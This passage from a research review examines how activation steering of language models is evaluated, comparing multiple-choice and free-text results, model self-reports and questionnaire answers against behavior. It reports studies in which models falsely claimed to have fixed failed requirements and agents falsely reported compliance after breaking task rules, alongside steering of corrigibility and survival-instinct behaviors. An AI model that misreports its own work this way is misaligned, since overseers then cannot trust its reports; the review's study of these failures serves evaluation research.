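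The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier, because steering only has to change one choice between two letters. In deployment, its effect must last through a whole response, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out. A model writing freely can also hedge or do something that neither listed answer describes.

### Corrigible in one format only

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of a steered model answering differently in the two formats. They told Llama 2 7B Chat that it was not controllable and must never let a user change it, then added a corrigibility vector with a multiplier of 2. When they asked whether it authorized a change to a more formal tone, it chose "Yes, I authorize this change" from two listed answers, but without the list it replied that it couldn't change its tone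 without proper authorization.

This is one question with one randomly sampled reply per format, so it shows that the formats can disagree but not how often. Another example in the same paper shows that a single reply can mislead by hiding an effect of steering. Under a vector for short-sightedness, the model wrote that it would wait a year for a better car. At the deciding word, "latter" (waiting) and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have chosen the immediate option. Without steering, none of the model's ten most likely words was short-sighted.

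Pres and colleagues also measured how steering changed the likelihood Llama assigned to replies that GPT-4 had written to 50 open-ended questions. The corrigibility vector had small and erratic effects. However, Llama might never produce replies like these.

### Studies that found agreement

Other researchers at the time thought multiple-choice results carried over to free text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-text answers from 1 to 10, and the ratings moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviors. In a 2023 post about the method, co-author Turner reported that Claude 2 rated 8% of the unsteered 7B model's answers as sycophantic, compared with 22% when the vector was added and 1% when it was subtracted. Tan and colleagues called open-ended generation the setting of ultimate interest but tested only multiple choice, because earlier work had found that results in the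 two settings generally correlate.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested seven behaviors on Llama 2 7B Chat with both multiple-choice questions and open-ended responses, and concluded that their findings generalize to open-ended responses. The table shows the difference between adding and subtracting a CAA vector in each format. The multiple-choice column is calculated from their published averages.

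| Behavior | Probability of the target answer | GPT-4 rating of free text (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64 points | 0.40 |
| Corrigibility | 61 points | 2.28 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 points | 0.22 |
| Self-awareness | 50 points | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 40 points | 0.89 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 points | 0.44 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 33 points | 2.66 |

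Every number is positive, so the effects have the same direction in both formats, but which behaviors are easy to steer depends on the format. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.46, which with seven behaviors is compatible with no relationship. Refusal has the largest effect in multiple choice and almost the smallest in free text.

The ranking of methods also differed between multiple choice and free text. In multiple choice, CAA beat three other ways of computing a vector on all seven behaviors when the vector was added. In free text, a classifier-based method beat CAA on three behaviors, including corrigibility (7.58 points to CAA's 2.28).

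Some of the disagreement could come from the procedure. Im and Li tuned the multiplier for multiple choice but fixed it at 1 for free text. They also made new vectors for free text from written-out answers instead of letters, so the study doesn't test whether a vector made from letters works in free text.

### Changing what the letters mean

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering follows an answer's letter or its meaning. They used scenarios from NormBank, a dataset that labels behavior as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They made vectors from pairs of scenarios with different labels, and answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

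They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector meant to promote "expected" should favor whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it encodes that meaning, but should still favor C if it encodes the letter. The table gives the average shift in log-likelihood across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

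| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

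These figures suggest that the letter accounts for roughly four-fifths of the original gain, if the effects of letter and meaning simply add. Each row averages three comparisons: taboo with normal, taboo with expected, and normal with expected. When two letters are swapped, a pure letter effect counts fully against the intended meaning in one comparison and half in its favor in each of the other two, so it cancels out in the average. The three rows with such a swap average 3.63 toward the letter and 0.92 toward the meaning. The sum is 4.55, close to the original 4.63.

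This was a severe test, because letter and meaning always coincided (f = 1 in the formula above) when Gao and colleagues made the vectors. The result also varied. When they changed the symbols and order of the options as well, Qwen2.5 followed the meaning more than the symbol, while the other three models followed the symbol more. On a dataset of actions labeled bad, ok or good, the average over the four models favored the meaning under all five reassignments.

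Averaging vectors made under all six letter assignments largely fixed the problem. The gain under the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but the gain when the model answered with the label itself, such as "expected", rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Using activations from before the answer options appeared was less effective, because it removed 98% of the letter effect but also more than half of the already small effect on meaning.

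### The original vectors in free text

Gao and colleagues also tested the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They had three language models score 918 free-text responses from 0 to 10 for the behavior, and used the median of the three scores for each response. The multiple-choice column uses log-likelihood, so the two columns can be compared only on the direction and reliability of the effects.

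| Behavior and model | Multiple choice | Free text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination, 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal, 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal, 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

Averaged over the two models, the free-text effects are +1.60 for hallucination, +1.11 for sycophancy and −0.13 for refusal. Multiple choice showed a large gain for refusal that didn't appear in the free text, and missed the gain for sycophancy. A researcher who used multiple choice to screen vectors would have discarded the sycophancy vector.

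Errors by the judges are unlikely to explain this. On 180 responses that people scored without knowing the model or steering condition, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with the human scores, as high as the correlation between the two annotators. The rank correlation for refusal alone was lower, at 0.65.

Letter preference doesn't explain the refusal result either. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the multiple-choice effects for refusal and hallucination stayed between 94% and 110% of their original size. A likelier explanation is that Llama 2 Chat already refused nearly all of the open requests. One judge's scores showed a change of 0.00 with an interval of 0.00 to 0.00, as unchanged refusals would produce. In that case, the test could not have detected an increase, and subtracting the vector would have been more informative.

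### Steering in both directions

Raj (2026) ran that kind of test in *How Far Can You Steer?*, using CAA on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layers by their effect on multiple-choice answers, then chose the strongest useful multiplier that kept the estimated loss on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the free-text answers from 0 to 4, with the model and condition hidden.

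| Behavior | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose in the intended order, which supports the free-text result from Gao and colleagues. Subtracting the refusal vector made the models refuse less, but adding it didn't make them refuse more. A ceiling effect probably doesn't fully explain this, since the unsteered average was well below 4.

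In free text, hallucination scores rose slightly whichever way Raj steered. On new multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the same vectors had the intended effect in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. Unfamiliar questions alone therefore don't explain the failure in free text, and the change of format is a more likely cause.

Much of the two studies' apparent disagreement on hallucination disappears when the models are of similar size. The increase that Gao and colleagues found comes almost entirely from the 13B model, and Raj tested nothing that large. On the 7B model, the effect Gao and colleagues found was small and could easily be due to chance. Size may not be the cause, though. Turner reported in 2023 that a hallucination vector seemed to help on the 7B model and gave "very confusing results" on the 13B one.

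Steering strength also differed. Gao and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 for free text and set no limit on damage to other abilities, while Raj set one that ruled out some stronger settings. Raj also used only 24 prompts per behavior and did not check the judge against human judgments, so Raj could have missed a modest effect.

Hallucination could have risen in both directions because steering caused general damage to the model. A less accurate model will state more falsehoods, whatever the vector means. Even with the benchmark limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by 10 points on average. This damage could account for some of the hallucination Gao and colleagues measured, and comparing their figures with the scores for the subtracted vector would show how much.

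### What a multiple-choice score supports

A higher multiple-choice score supports the claim that steering changes which listed answer the model gives the highest probability. That is the behavior of interest for an application that only picks from a fixed list, such as one that sorts messages into categories. The claim still needs controls, because almost any disturbance can move the probabilities somewhat.

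In each of 109 steering settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 random vectors of the same length. The real vectors raised the target probability by 12 points on average, while the random ones had almost no effect. A stricter control shuffles which answer in each pair counts as the target before averaging. The shuffled vectors come from the same prompts, so they can keep quirks of the format that a random direction would lack. Their average effect was also close to zero, but the real vector beat nearly all of them in only 73% of settings, whereas it beat nearly all of the random vectors in 96%.

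Neither control shows whether a vector steers toward an answer's letter or its meaning. To test this, the researcher has to keep the vector fixed while swapping the letters, using other symbols, and having the model answer in words. A vector that fails this test may still be usable after averaging over letter assignments.

The refusal vector passed the letter swap but didn't increase refusals in free text, so claims about what a model writes need a free-text test. That test should use the same questions without the listed answers and compare replies with the vector added, with it subtracted and with no steering. Replies that never finish should count as failures. Raj excluded them from the scores, but with the refusal vector subtracted, Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of its 24 replies even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A test that scores only one answer letter could not have revealed this problem.

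## Models asked about their own output and about being steered

The easiest way to evaluate free text is to ask the model that wrote it, which takes only one extra prompt. The model might also have information about its text or its activations that an outside scorer lacks. Developers already rely on self-assessment when a coding agent reviews its own patch or a model filters its own synthetic data.

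### Claims of success that a program can check

*Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested small Qwen models on Chinese prompts with explicit requests, such as a length or a number of list items. In one experiment, a program gave a 7-billion-parameter model a list of the requests its answer had failed, with the target values. The model had to fix only those items and report on each. Its reports marked 25 items as fixed, but only 7 passed when the program checked again, so 72% of the claims were false. Of the 27 responses, 13 contained only the report and no answer.

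Models also made such claims without being asked. Among 233 answers by two other Qwen models, Yuan's program found 29 that contained a character count or a claim to meet the required length. Of these claims, 12 were true, 16 were false and one was impossible to check. One answer included a claim that it exceeded the required 501 characters, but its body had 438. No answer included a statement that it was too short.

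These counts are small, and the 233 answers all came from prompts where the model's first attempt had failed at least one request, which makes false claims more likely than usual. The checker also made mistakes. In an audit of its first version, only 30 of 94 "violated" verdicts on answer structure were right. If that version graded the 25 repairs, some of the 18 claims counted as false may have been true. Its verdicts on length were mostly reliable, so the second result is more trustworthy.

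*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents on realistic work tasks with rules to follow and sorted the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Violations | Falsely reported compliance | Described the action without calling it a violation | Disclosed the violation | Left it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
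| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

Two other models, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never falsely reported compliance, but they had only ten and five violations to report, respectively. Zero false reports in five violations is compatible with a true rate of about 50%. Self-reports were least informative for the six models that broke rules most often. These models disclosed the violation in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 runs, while each of the other six disclosed it in most of its runs.

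Yuan's 72% is the share of claims that were false, while the agents' figures are false positive rates, so the two aren't directly comparable. The share of false claims also depends on how common failures are, as with toxicity flags. If an agent claims compliance after every compliant run and after 60% of its violations, 3% of its claims are false when it complies on 95% of runs, and 38% when it complies on half.

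All of these claims concern requests with a fairly clear answer. They don't show how often a model wrongly says its text is cheerful or formal, which would require a comparison with human readers' judgments.

### Failing to notice a broken constraint

Language models often fail to notice a broken constraint in any text, so a model can falsely claim success without being biased toward its own work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 820 instruction-output pairs. Each instruction combined requirements on tone or topic with requirements that code can check, such as a word count. The output followed the whole instruction in 391 pairs and broke at least one requirement in the other 429.

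They compared a plain LLM judge with a system that splits the instruction into separate requirements. For each requirement that code can check, a language model writes a short Python program. The system uses a separate prompt to judge tone or topic, and a logic solver combines the results. The table gives the share of outputs that each method accepted, calculated from the published precision and recall.

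| Model | Plain judge: good outputs | Plain judge: violating outputs | With code: good outputs | With code: violating outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 81% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 81% | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 58% | 92% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72% | 27% | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 12% | 75% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 84% | 25% | 7% |

Without prompt optimization, GPT-4.1 as a judge accepted 347 of the 429 violating outputs and rejected 2 good ones. Su and colleagues observed that it tends to estimate word counts instead of counting the words. After automatic prompt optimization, it accepted only 41 violating outputs but rejected 173 good ones.

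Checking outputs with code removed most of the errors for the stronger models. GPT-4o-mini did badly because it often treated a topic as something code could check, for example by searching an essay on education for the word "education". With GPT-4.1, the system still accepted 23 outputs that violated the instruction. In all 23, the model changed the text while copying it into the checking program, and the changed text met the instruction. A program that reads the original file would avoid this.

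The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may count better. The result still matters for self-assessment, because a model that can't tell whether a text has 200 words can't reliably tell whether its own text does.

The way a model checks its work can add a further bias. *S²R* (2025) trained models to verify and correct their own answers. The models leaned toward calling an answer correct when they verified it by solving the problem again, but their errors were more balanced when they checked it from a different angle. This is probably because a second attempt repeats the mistakes of the first and reaches the same wrong answer. Something similar could happen with tone if the model grades a text by the same mistaken idea of formality that it used to write it.

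### Agreement between writer and grader

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether models apply the same idea when producing output and when judging it. They asked ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as an example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new prompt whether the result had that property. The tests covered 491 concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks. Scores are corrected for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means the model always confirmed its own work.

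| What the model had to write and then judge | Average over ten models |
|---|---|
| A valid example of the concept | 0.89 |
| Something that is not an example | 0.67 |
| A right answer with a correct explanation | 0.66 |
| A right answer with a wrong explanation | 0.58 |
| A right answer with an incomplete explanation | −0.08 |

Models differed widely on the same test. For non-examples, GPT-5 scored 0.91 and Mistral Large scored −0.44, so Mistral Large disagreed with itself more often than expected by chance. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line at a soccer stadium, listed attributes such as being clearly marked, and then denied that the line had all of them.

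A model can have high agreement and still be inaccurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these scores with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes (p = 0.036). This relationship appeared only in comparisons between models, since a model's consistency on a particular concept didn't predict its mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The comparison included only ten models, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

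One possible explanation is a tendency to say yes. A model that approves everything gets a perfect score on a test where the consistent answer is "yes, this has the property", even after correcting for chance. Such a model would presumably also approve a flawed diagnosis. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from this tendency.

### Moving the check outside the model

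When code can measure the target, a developer can use the model only to write and edit, without asking it to assess its own output. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, did this for reading level. They averaged four standard formulas that estimate a US school grade from surface features such as sentence and word length. They then defined five difficulty levels as ranges of that average, with grades 10 to 12 as the middle level.

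With a single prompt, three commercial models hit the target grade band on only 32 of 114 passages, or 21% to 32% per model, although the passages were usually close to the requested length. The errors were systematic, with text about 2 to 3 grades below the center of the band at the two easiest levels and 9 to 12 grades above it at the two hardest.

In the closed loop, code measures an existing passage and decides whether the model should replace words, restructure sentences or both. It keeps the edit only if the grade moves closer to the target and the text retains enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. The retention score is:

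fidelity = 0.45 × names kept + 0.35 × numbers kept + 0.20 × keywords kept

An edit needs a score of at least 0.72, and the loop stops when the text reaches the band or after five rounds. The loop succeeded on 229 of 240 passages, with success rates of 93% to 99% per model, and took fewer than two rounds on average. The single prompts produced new passages while the loop edited existing ones, so the two conditions aren't perfectly matched. But two models were tested in both conditions, and both did better with the loop. GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 32% to 93%, and Grok 4.1 Fast's rose from 21% to 99%.

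Zhou and colleagues point out that the loop edits the text until it meets the same criterion that scores it. This is fine when the target is defined by the formula, since the formula is then the ground truth. As a measure of how difficult readers find the text, though, the score has the same problem as one from a classifier that guided the generation, and no people rated the passages. The fidelity score would also miss an edit that changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", because every name and number stays the same.

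Yuan's experiments also suggest that the outside check produces gains that a request for more care does not. When a program named the failed requests and controlled the length, the number of answers from the 7B model that met every detected request rose from 209 to 284 out of 329. A general message asking the model to answer again and meet all the requirements fixed 12 answers and broke 10. However, two LLM judges examined samples of repaired answers from the 3B and 14B models and found that a complete rewrite had made 52% to 78% of the previously usable answers unusable.

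### Self-preference

Self-preference is the tendency of a model to rate its own text higher than equally good text by another author. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite earlier work, including a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, that found LLM evaluators systematically favor their own output or style. Han and Kim compared judges with human votes and found that three of five judges favored systems from their own maker. This is consistent with self-preference, although a judge and a system from the same maker may be different models.

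A model that gives its own text higher scores may simply write better text, so measuring self-preference requires a ground truth for both authors. Subtracting the human acceptance rate from the model's acceptance rate seems to be enough, but it can mislead. Suppose readers accept 85% of a model's own texts and 70% of a rival's. The model, acting as judge, accepts 95% of the real successes and 60% of the real failures, whoever wrote them. It then accepts 89.75% of its own texts and 84.5% of the rival's:

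own: 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.8975

rival: 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.845

The judge overstates its own success rate by about 5 points and the rival's by 14.5, so it appears to be biased against itself by about 10 points even though it treats both authors identically. The same arithmetic could cancel out a real preference of that size. A sounder method is to compare the judge's true and false positive rates on the two authors' texts directly.

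Yuan's figures and those from *Unfinished-Bench* cannot establish self-preference, because each model reported only on its own work. Agents falsely reported compliance after up to 63% of their violations, but GPT-4.1 accepted 81% of violating outputs in a test where it did not judge its own work. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but general leniency is clearly large enough to produce many false claims of success.

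A model could have a higher false positive rate on its own text without favoring that text. If it breaks a rule because it misunderstood the rule, it will probably miss the violation when it checks. It might miss the same violation in another author's text, but that violation would be less common there. To isolate favoritism, researchers would have to compare the model's verdicts on the same kinds of failure in its own text and in the other author's.

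### Predicting one's own behavior

A model that grades finished text poorly might still know how it tends to respond. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested this by asking models about their own behavior and then sampling their responses to check. In one example, the answer to a math problem is two people's combined weight, 623 pounds. A modified version adds a note that one person's recorded weight is a pound less than the problem implies. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all predicted that the note wouldn't change their answer. But GPT-5.5 changed it to 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini in all 10. Claude changed it in 3, so it correctly predicted its usual answer.

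The benchmark has nine tasks, covering math, coding, safety and social bias. In a test of different prompt wordings, Zeng and colleagues published the raw scores below, which are averages for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five of the tasks.

| Question to the model | Form of answer | Raw score, six models | Highest possible skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | Yes or no | 0.76 | 0.50 |
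| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Choice | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | Choice | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Probability | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| How likely is a given feature to appear in your output? | Probability | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| How likely is this edit to change your output? | Probability | – | 0.25 |
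| How confident did you say you were earlier? | Probability | – | 0.25 |
| What will your full output be? | Text | – | 1 |
| What edit would change your answer? | Text | – | 1 |

The raw averages of 0.77 and 0.79 are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answers 50% would score at least 0.75. For a question that asks for a probability, a report r scores 1 − (r − g)², where g is the true rate. An answer of 50% is never off by more than 0.5, so it loses at most 0.25, even though it requires no information about the model's own behavior.

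The question about features is the closest to predicting a control success rate, and the errors on it can be large. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code for one problem would call any function from a list, but only one of its five programs did. The prediction still scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48.

Zeng and colleagues therefore also report skill, which subtracts from the model's score the score of a simple predictor that uses only the model's overall tendencies. If edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95, so a model that scores 0.95 has a skill of 0. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147.

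They compare that figure with a ceiling of 1, but even perfect self-knowledge couldn't reach 1. On yes-or-no questions, the simple predictor is right at least half the time, so the skill can't exceed 0.5. On the probability questions, predicting the average has a loss of no more than the variance of g, which is at most 0.25. The last column of the table follows from this reasoning and averages 0.54. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore achieved at least a quarter of what was possible, which is still modest.

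Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward accurate self-reports on questions built from about 100 other datasets. This raised average skill in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and training on one kind of question often improved answers to others. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't transfer reliably. Training only on longer conversations, where the model had to predict how a judge would score its later behavior, improved Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen worse.

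The improvement probably didn't come from introspection. If a model had special access to its own workings, it should predict itself better than another model can, but after training on one of the tasks, Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. The evidence is mixed, because Qwen and GPT-OSS did show an advantage at predicting themselves on that task. For most practical purposes, a model's forecast of its own behavior seems about as reliable as another capable model's, and sampling a few outputs is better than either.

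### Detecting a steering vector

Some researchers have instead asked the steered model whether anyone has altered its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report when a vector for a concept such as "London" had been added and to name the concept. On 121 concepts left out of training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none.

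The trained detector worked well on vectors calculated by other methods if they pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, but it detected only 1% of those from principal component analysis. A developer couldn't rely on such a model to detect every kind of steering.

Training models to detect steering also did not make them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and every trained model gave the intended wrong answer more often than its untrained version did. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14% to 40%. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on math word problems from 83% to 13%, and the trained Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%.

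### When steering makes a model say yes

Asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" has a serious flaw in small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength, and measured how much each injection raised the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". They then did the same with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

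The two sets of shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The difference between them was −0.006 on the model's internal scale for word scores, with a margin of 0.033. The apparent detection was a by-product of the injection making the model more inclined to say yes to anything.

The same bias could affect a steered model's statements about its text. If a vector for enthusiasm also raises the probability of "yes", the model may agree that its reply is enthusiastic for reasons unrelated to the reply. Asking the model a few questions whose answer is obviously "no", with the same vector applied, would reveal this.

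Hahami and colleagues kept a general inclination to say yes from helping the model by injecting the vector into one of several numbered sentences and asking which one it was. The 8B model could do this in some settings, but it was far from dependable. With ten sentences, it was always right at the best combination of layer and strength, but it averaged 16.8% over all combinations, compared with 10% for guessing. On a second task, choosing which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, it averaged 44.1%, below the 50% expected by chance.

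Fine-tuning on the first task raised the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 9.6% to 60.6%. On the second task, which it had not been trained on, its average rose from 30.2% to 52.2% at best. Hahami and colleagues treat the rise as evidence of a general ability, but 52.2% is close to chance.

Larger models seem to do better on the original question. Hahami and colleagues report that Lindsey's earlier study asked Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the same kind of control questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found moderate detection rates in two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, with no false positives under several wordings of the question.

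The absence of false positives alone doesn't rule out the "yes" confound, because those trials had no injection to push the model toward "yes". Reversed vectors provide stronger evidence against it. If one direction in the model's activations produced the "yes", adding the difference between two concept vectors could push the model toward that answer, but adding the opposite vector would push it away. Gemma reported an injection with both vectors in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts. A single direction still mattered, since replacing a detectable concept's component along it with that of a concept that usually went undetected lowered the detection rate from 66% to 39%.

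The model could tell injected trials from ordinary ones only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that did not. At a moderate injection strength, the post-trained model detected 10.8% of injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false positives, which suggests that post-training also teaches models to deny having such internal states.

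At a detection rate of 10.8% with no false positives, a "yes" is strong evidence of steering, but a "no" is very little evidence against it. If half of the trials involve an injection, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 47%.

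## Questionnaire answers and task behavior after steering

When steering targets a disposition such as caution about risk, behavior in a task is the ground truth, but a personality questionnaire is easier to administer. To test whether the two agree, researchers steer a model, have it rate statements about itself, observe it in a task, and compare both results with those of the unsteered model. The ratings are used to predict behavior, unlike a model's grade for a text it has already written.

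Several of these studies use the Columbia Card Task, which psychologists developed to measure risk-taking. The prompt specifies how many of 32 face-down cards are bad and what each card is worth, and the model responds with the number it will turn over. Good cards add points, while a bad card subtracts points and ends the round, so turning over more cards means taking more risk.

### Persona prompts

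*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) steered 12 models with persona prompts. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to Llama 3.1 405B and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One persona was agreeable, a trait associated in people with deferring to others, and the other was high in self-regulation, which is associated with taking fewer risks.

For the agreeable persona, the behavioral test measured sycophancy. The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and the score was how often the model switched. For the self-regulated persona, the test was the card task. Han and colleagues then used logistic regression to test how well each score predicted whether a run had used the persona. The scores were standardized, so with a coefficient of β, the odds that a run used the persona are multiplied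 by e^β for each standard deviation increase in the score. The ranges cover three ways of writing the persona prompt.

| Persona | Self-rating of the same trait: β | Behavior in the task: β |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (cards turned) |

A coefficient of 3.6 multiplies the odds by 37, while one of 0.32 multiplies them by only 1.4. The persona was therefore easy to detect from the questionnaire answers, but mostly not from behavior. Sycophancy did rise significantly under at least one version of the agreeable prompt, so the persona had some effect on behavior, though an inconsistent one.

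The choice of tests explains part of the contrast. The personas consisted of keywords for a trait, and the model then rated statements about that same trait, so a high score may show only that it followed its prompt. In the card task, the model also had instructions to maximize its total points. A disciplined player would turn over however many cards give the best expected score, which could be more than before. The lack of an effect on the number of cards turned is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than the small effect on sycophancy.

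When models were given no trait persona, their self-ratings also did not reliably predict their behavior. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B did best, with 82% of all its associations in the human direction.

### Specific questions in the same conversation

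Broad personality traits predict specific behavior poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues tested whether questions based on the theory of planned behavior would work better. The theory holds that the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform that action. The model therefore rates whether it intends to flip cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is a cautious person. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

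The experiment crossed three factors. The questionnaire covered either specific intentions and attitudes or the Big Five personality traits. Models answered it either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The runs differed either in persona or in settings such as temperature and system prompt. Eleven models did the card task, a sycophancy test, an honesty test of how they rated and revised their confidence in factual answers, and a test of stereotyped word associations.

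The table shows results for the specific questions when only the settings varied. The first two columns of figures give the average correlation between questionnaire and behavior within each model. The last two show how closely the answers and the behavior each matched across the two arrangements.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of answers | Stability of behavior |
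|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. No Big Five trait had a correlation above 0.07 under the same conditions. Some of the gap that Han and colleagues found could therefore come from asking about the wrong thing.

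For sycophancy, giving the questionnaire in the same conversation as the task changed the model's behavior. In Qwen3 235B, sycophantic behavior when the two shared a conversation had a correlation of −0.96 with behavior when they were separate. Random variation would give a correlation near zero, so the questionnaire's presence must have reversed the pattern. The self-report matched the behavior partly because the questionnaire had changed that behavior. An auditor who combines the two in one conversation could conclude that sycophancy is under control, but this may not hold for users, who will use the model without the questionnaire.

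When the conversations were separate, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behavior across tasks. Personas made the answers more stable in 75% of model-task combinations, but didn't restore the link to behavior in any of the other nine models. For honesty, personas weakened the link from 0.53 to 0.38.

For the card task, both measures may have been too unstable to correlate strongly. If the last two columns of the table represent their reliability, even a perfect link between intention and behavior would give a correlation of only √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31. Each correlation also pools questions about two opposite policies, such as cautious and gain-seeking play, with the sign of the behavior score adjusted to match. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between the two sets of questions rather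 than between runs.

Stronger stated intentions to avoid bias reliably went with more stereotyped associations, so anyone who took the answers at face value would be misled.

### Nine ways to build a steering vector

Personas and questionnaires both work through text, so shared wording can connect or separate them in misleading ways. The same steering vector can be used in both settings without adding words to the prompt. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues used vectors to push four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward risk-taking.

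They built the vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families according to the source:

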